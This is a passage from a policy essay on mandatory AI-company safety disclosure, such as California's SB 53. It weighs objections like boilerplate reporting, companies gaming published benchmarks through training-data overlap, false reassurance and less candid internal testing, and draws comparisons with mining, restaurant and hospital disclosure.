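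These difficulties limit what anyone can prove, but disclosure could still work at AI companies in some of the ways it worked in mining. Senior executives may also pay more attention to a safety record they have to approve, and staff may find it easier to object when a colleague wants to break a public promise. Researchers could look for these intermediate effects by checking whether promised tests happened on time or how often safety concerns changed a release date.

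### Objections and replies

Much of what companies publish may be boilerplate. As with pay, the best remedy is to ask for specific facts. The transparency index included such questions when it raised its standards, but companies could decline to answer them. Specific questions therefore work better in a law than in a voluntary index.

Companies and officials can also game a published measure. Jin and Leslie, cited by Christensen and colleagues, found that restaurant hygiene inspectors became more likely to give scores just above a grade cut-off once they knew that customers would see the grades. An AI company could train a model on material that overlaps with a test and then publish an impressive result. Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much their training data overlapped with their tests.

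A good response to gaming is to check the published measure against one the company does not control. Christensen and colleagues looked at injuries as well as citations, and Dranove and colleagues followed patients who never had surgery. For AI, outside testers could choose some of their own tests and keep them secret until the model is ready. This would make gaming harder, but it requires more access than SB 53 guarantees.

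Some critics worry more about false reassurance. A hospital or bank that sees a detailed framework may assume that someone has checked it, and take fewer precautions of its own. This is a serious concern where nobody has checked, as with most claims in California today. But customers also use AI models whose developers publish nothing, and they may feel just as safe with those. Researchers could run a simple experiment to test whether a framework makes readers too trusting, for example by showing buyers the same model with and without its framework. In the meantime, developers could state prominently which claims an outsider has verified.

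The hardest objection to answer is that staff may be less candid, or avoid embarrassing tests, if the company has to publish the results. There may already be a similar problem with training data. Wan and colleagues think copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing it, and the 13 companies earned an average of only 15% of the points for disclosing its basic properties.

Lawmakers can reduce this problem by requiring particular tests, so that a company can't avoid a bad result by not testing for it, and by having companies report the most sensitive findings only to officials. But confidentiality also weakens disclosure, because customers, investors and most staff can't respond to a report they never see. The effect then depends almost entirely on whether officials understand the report and are willing to act on it.
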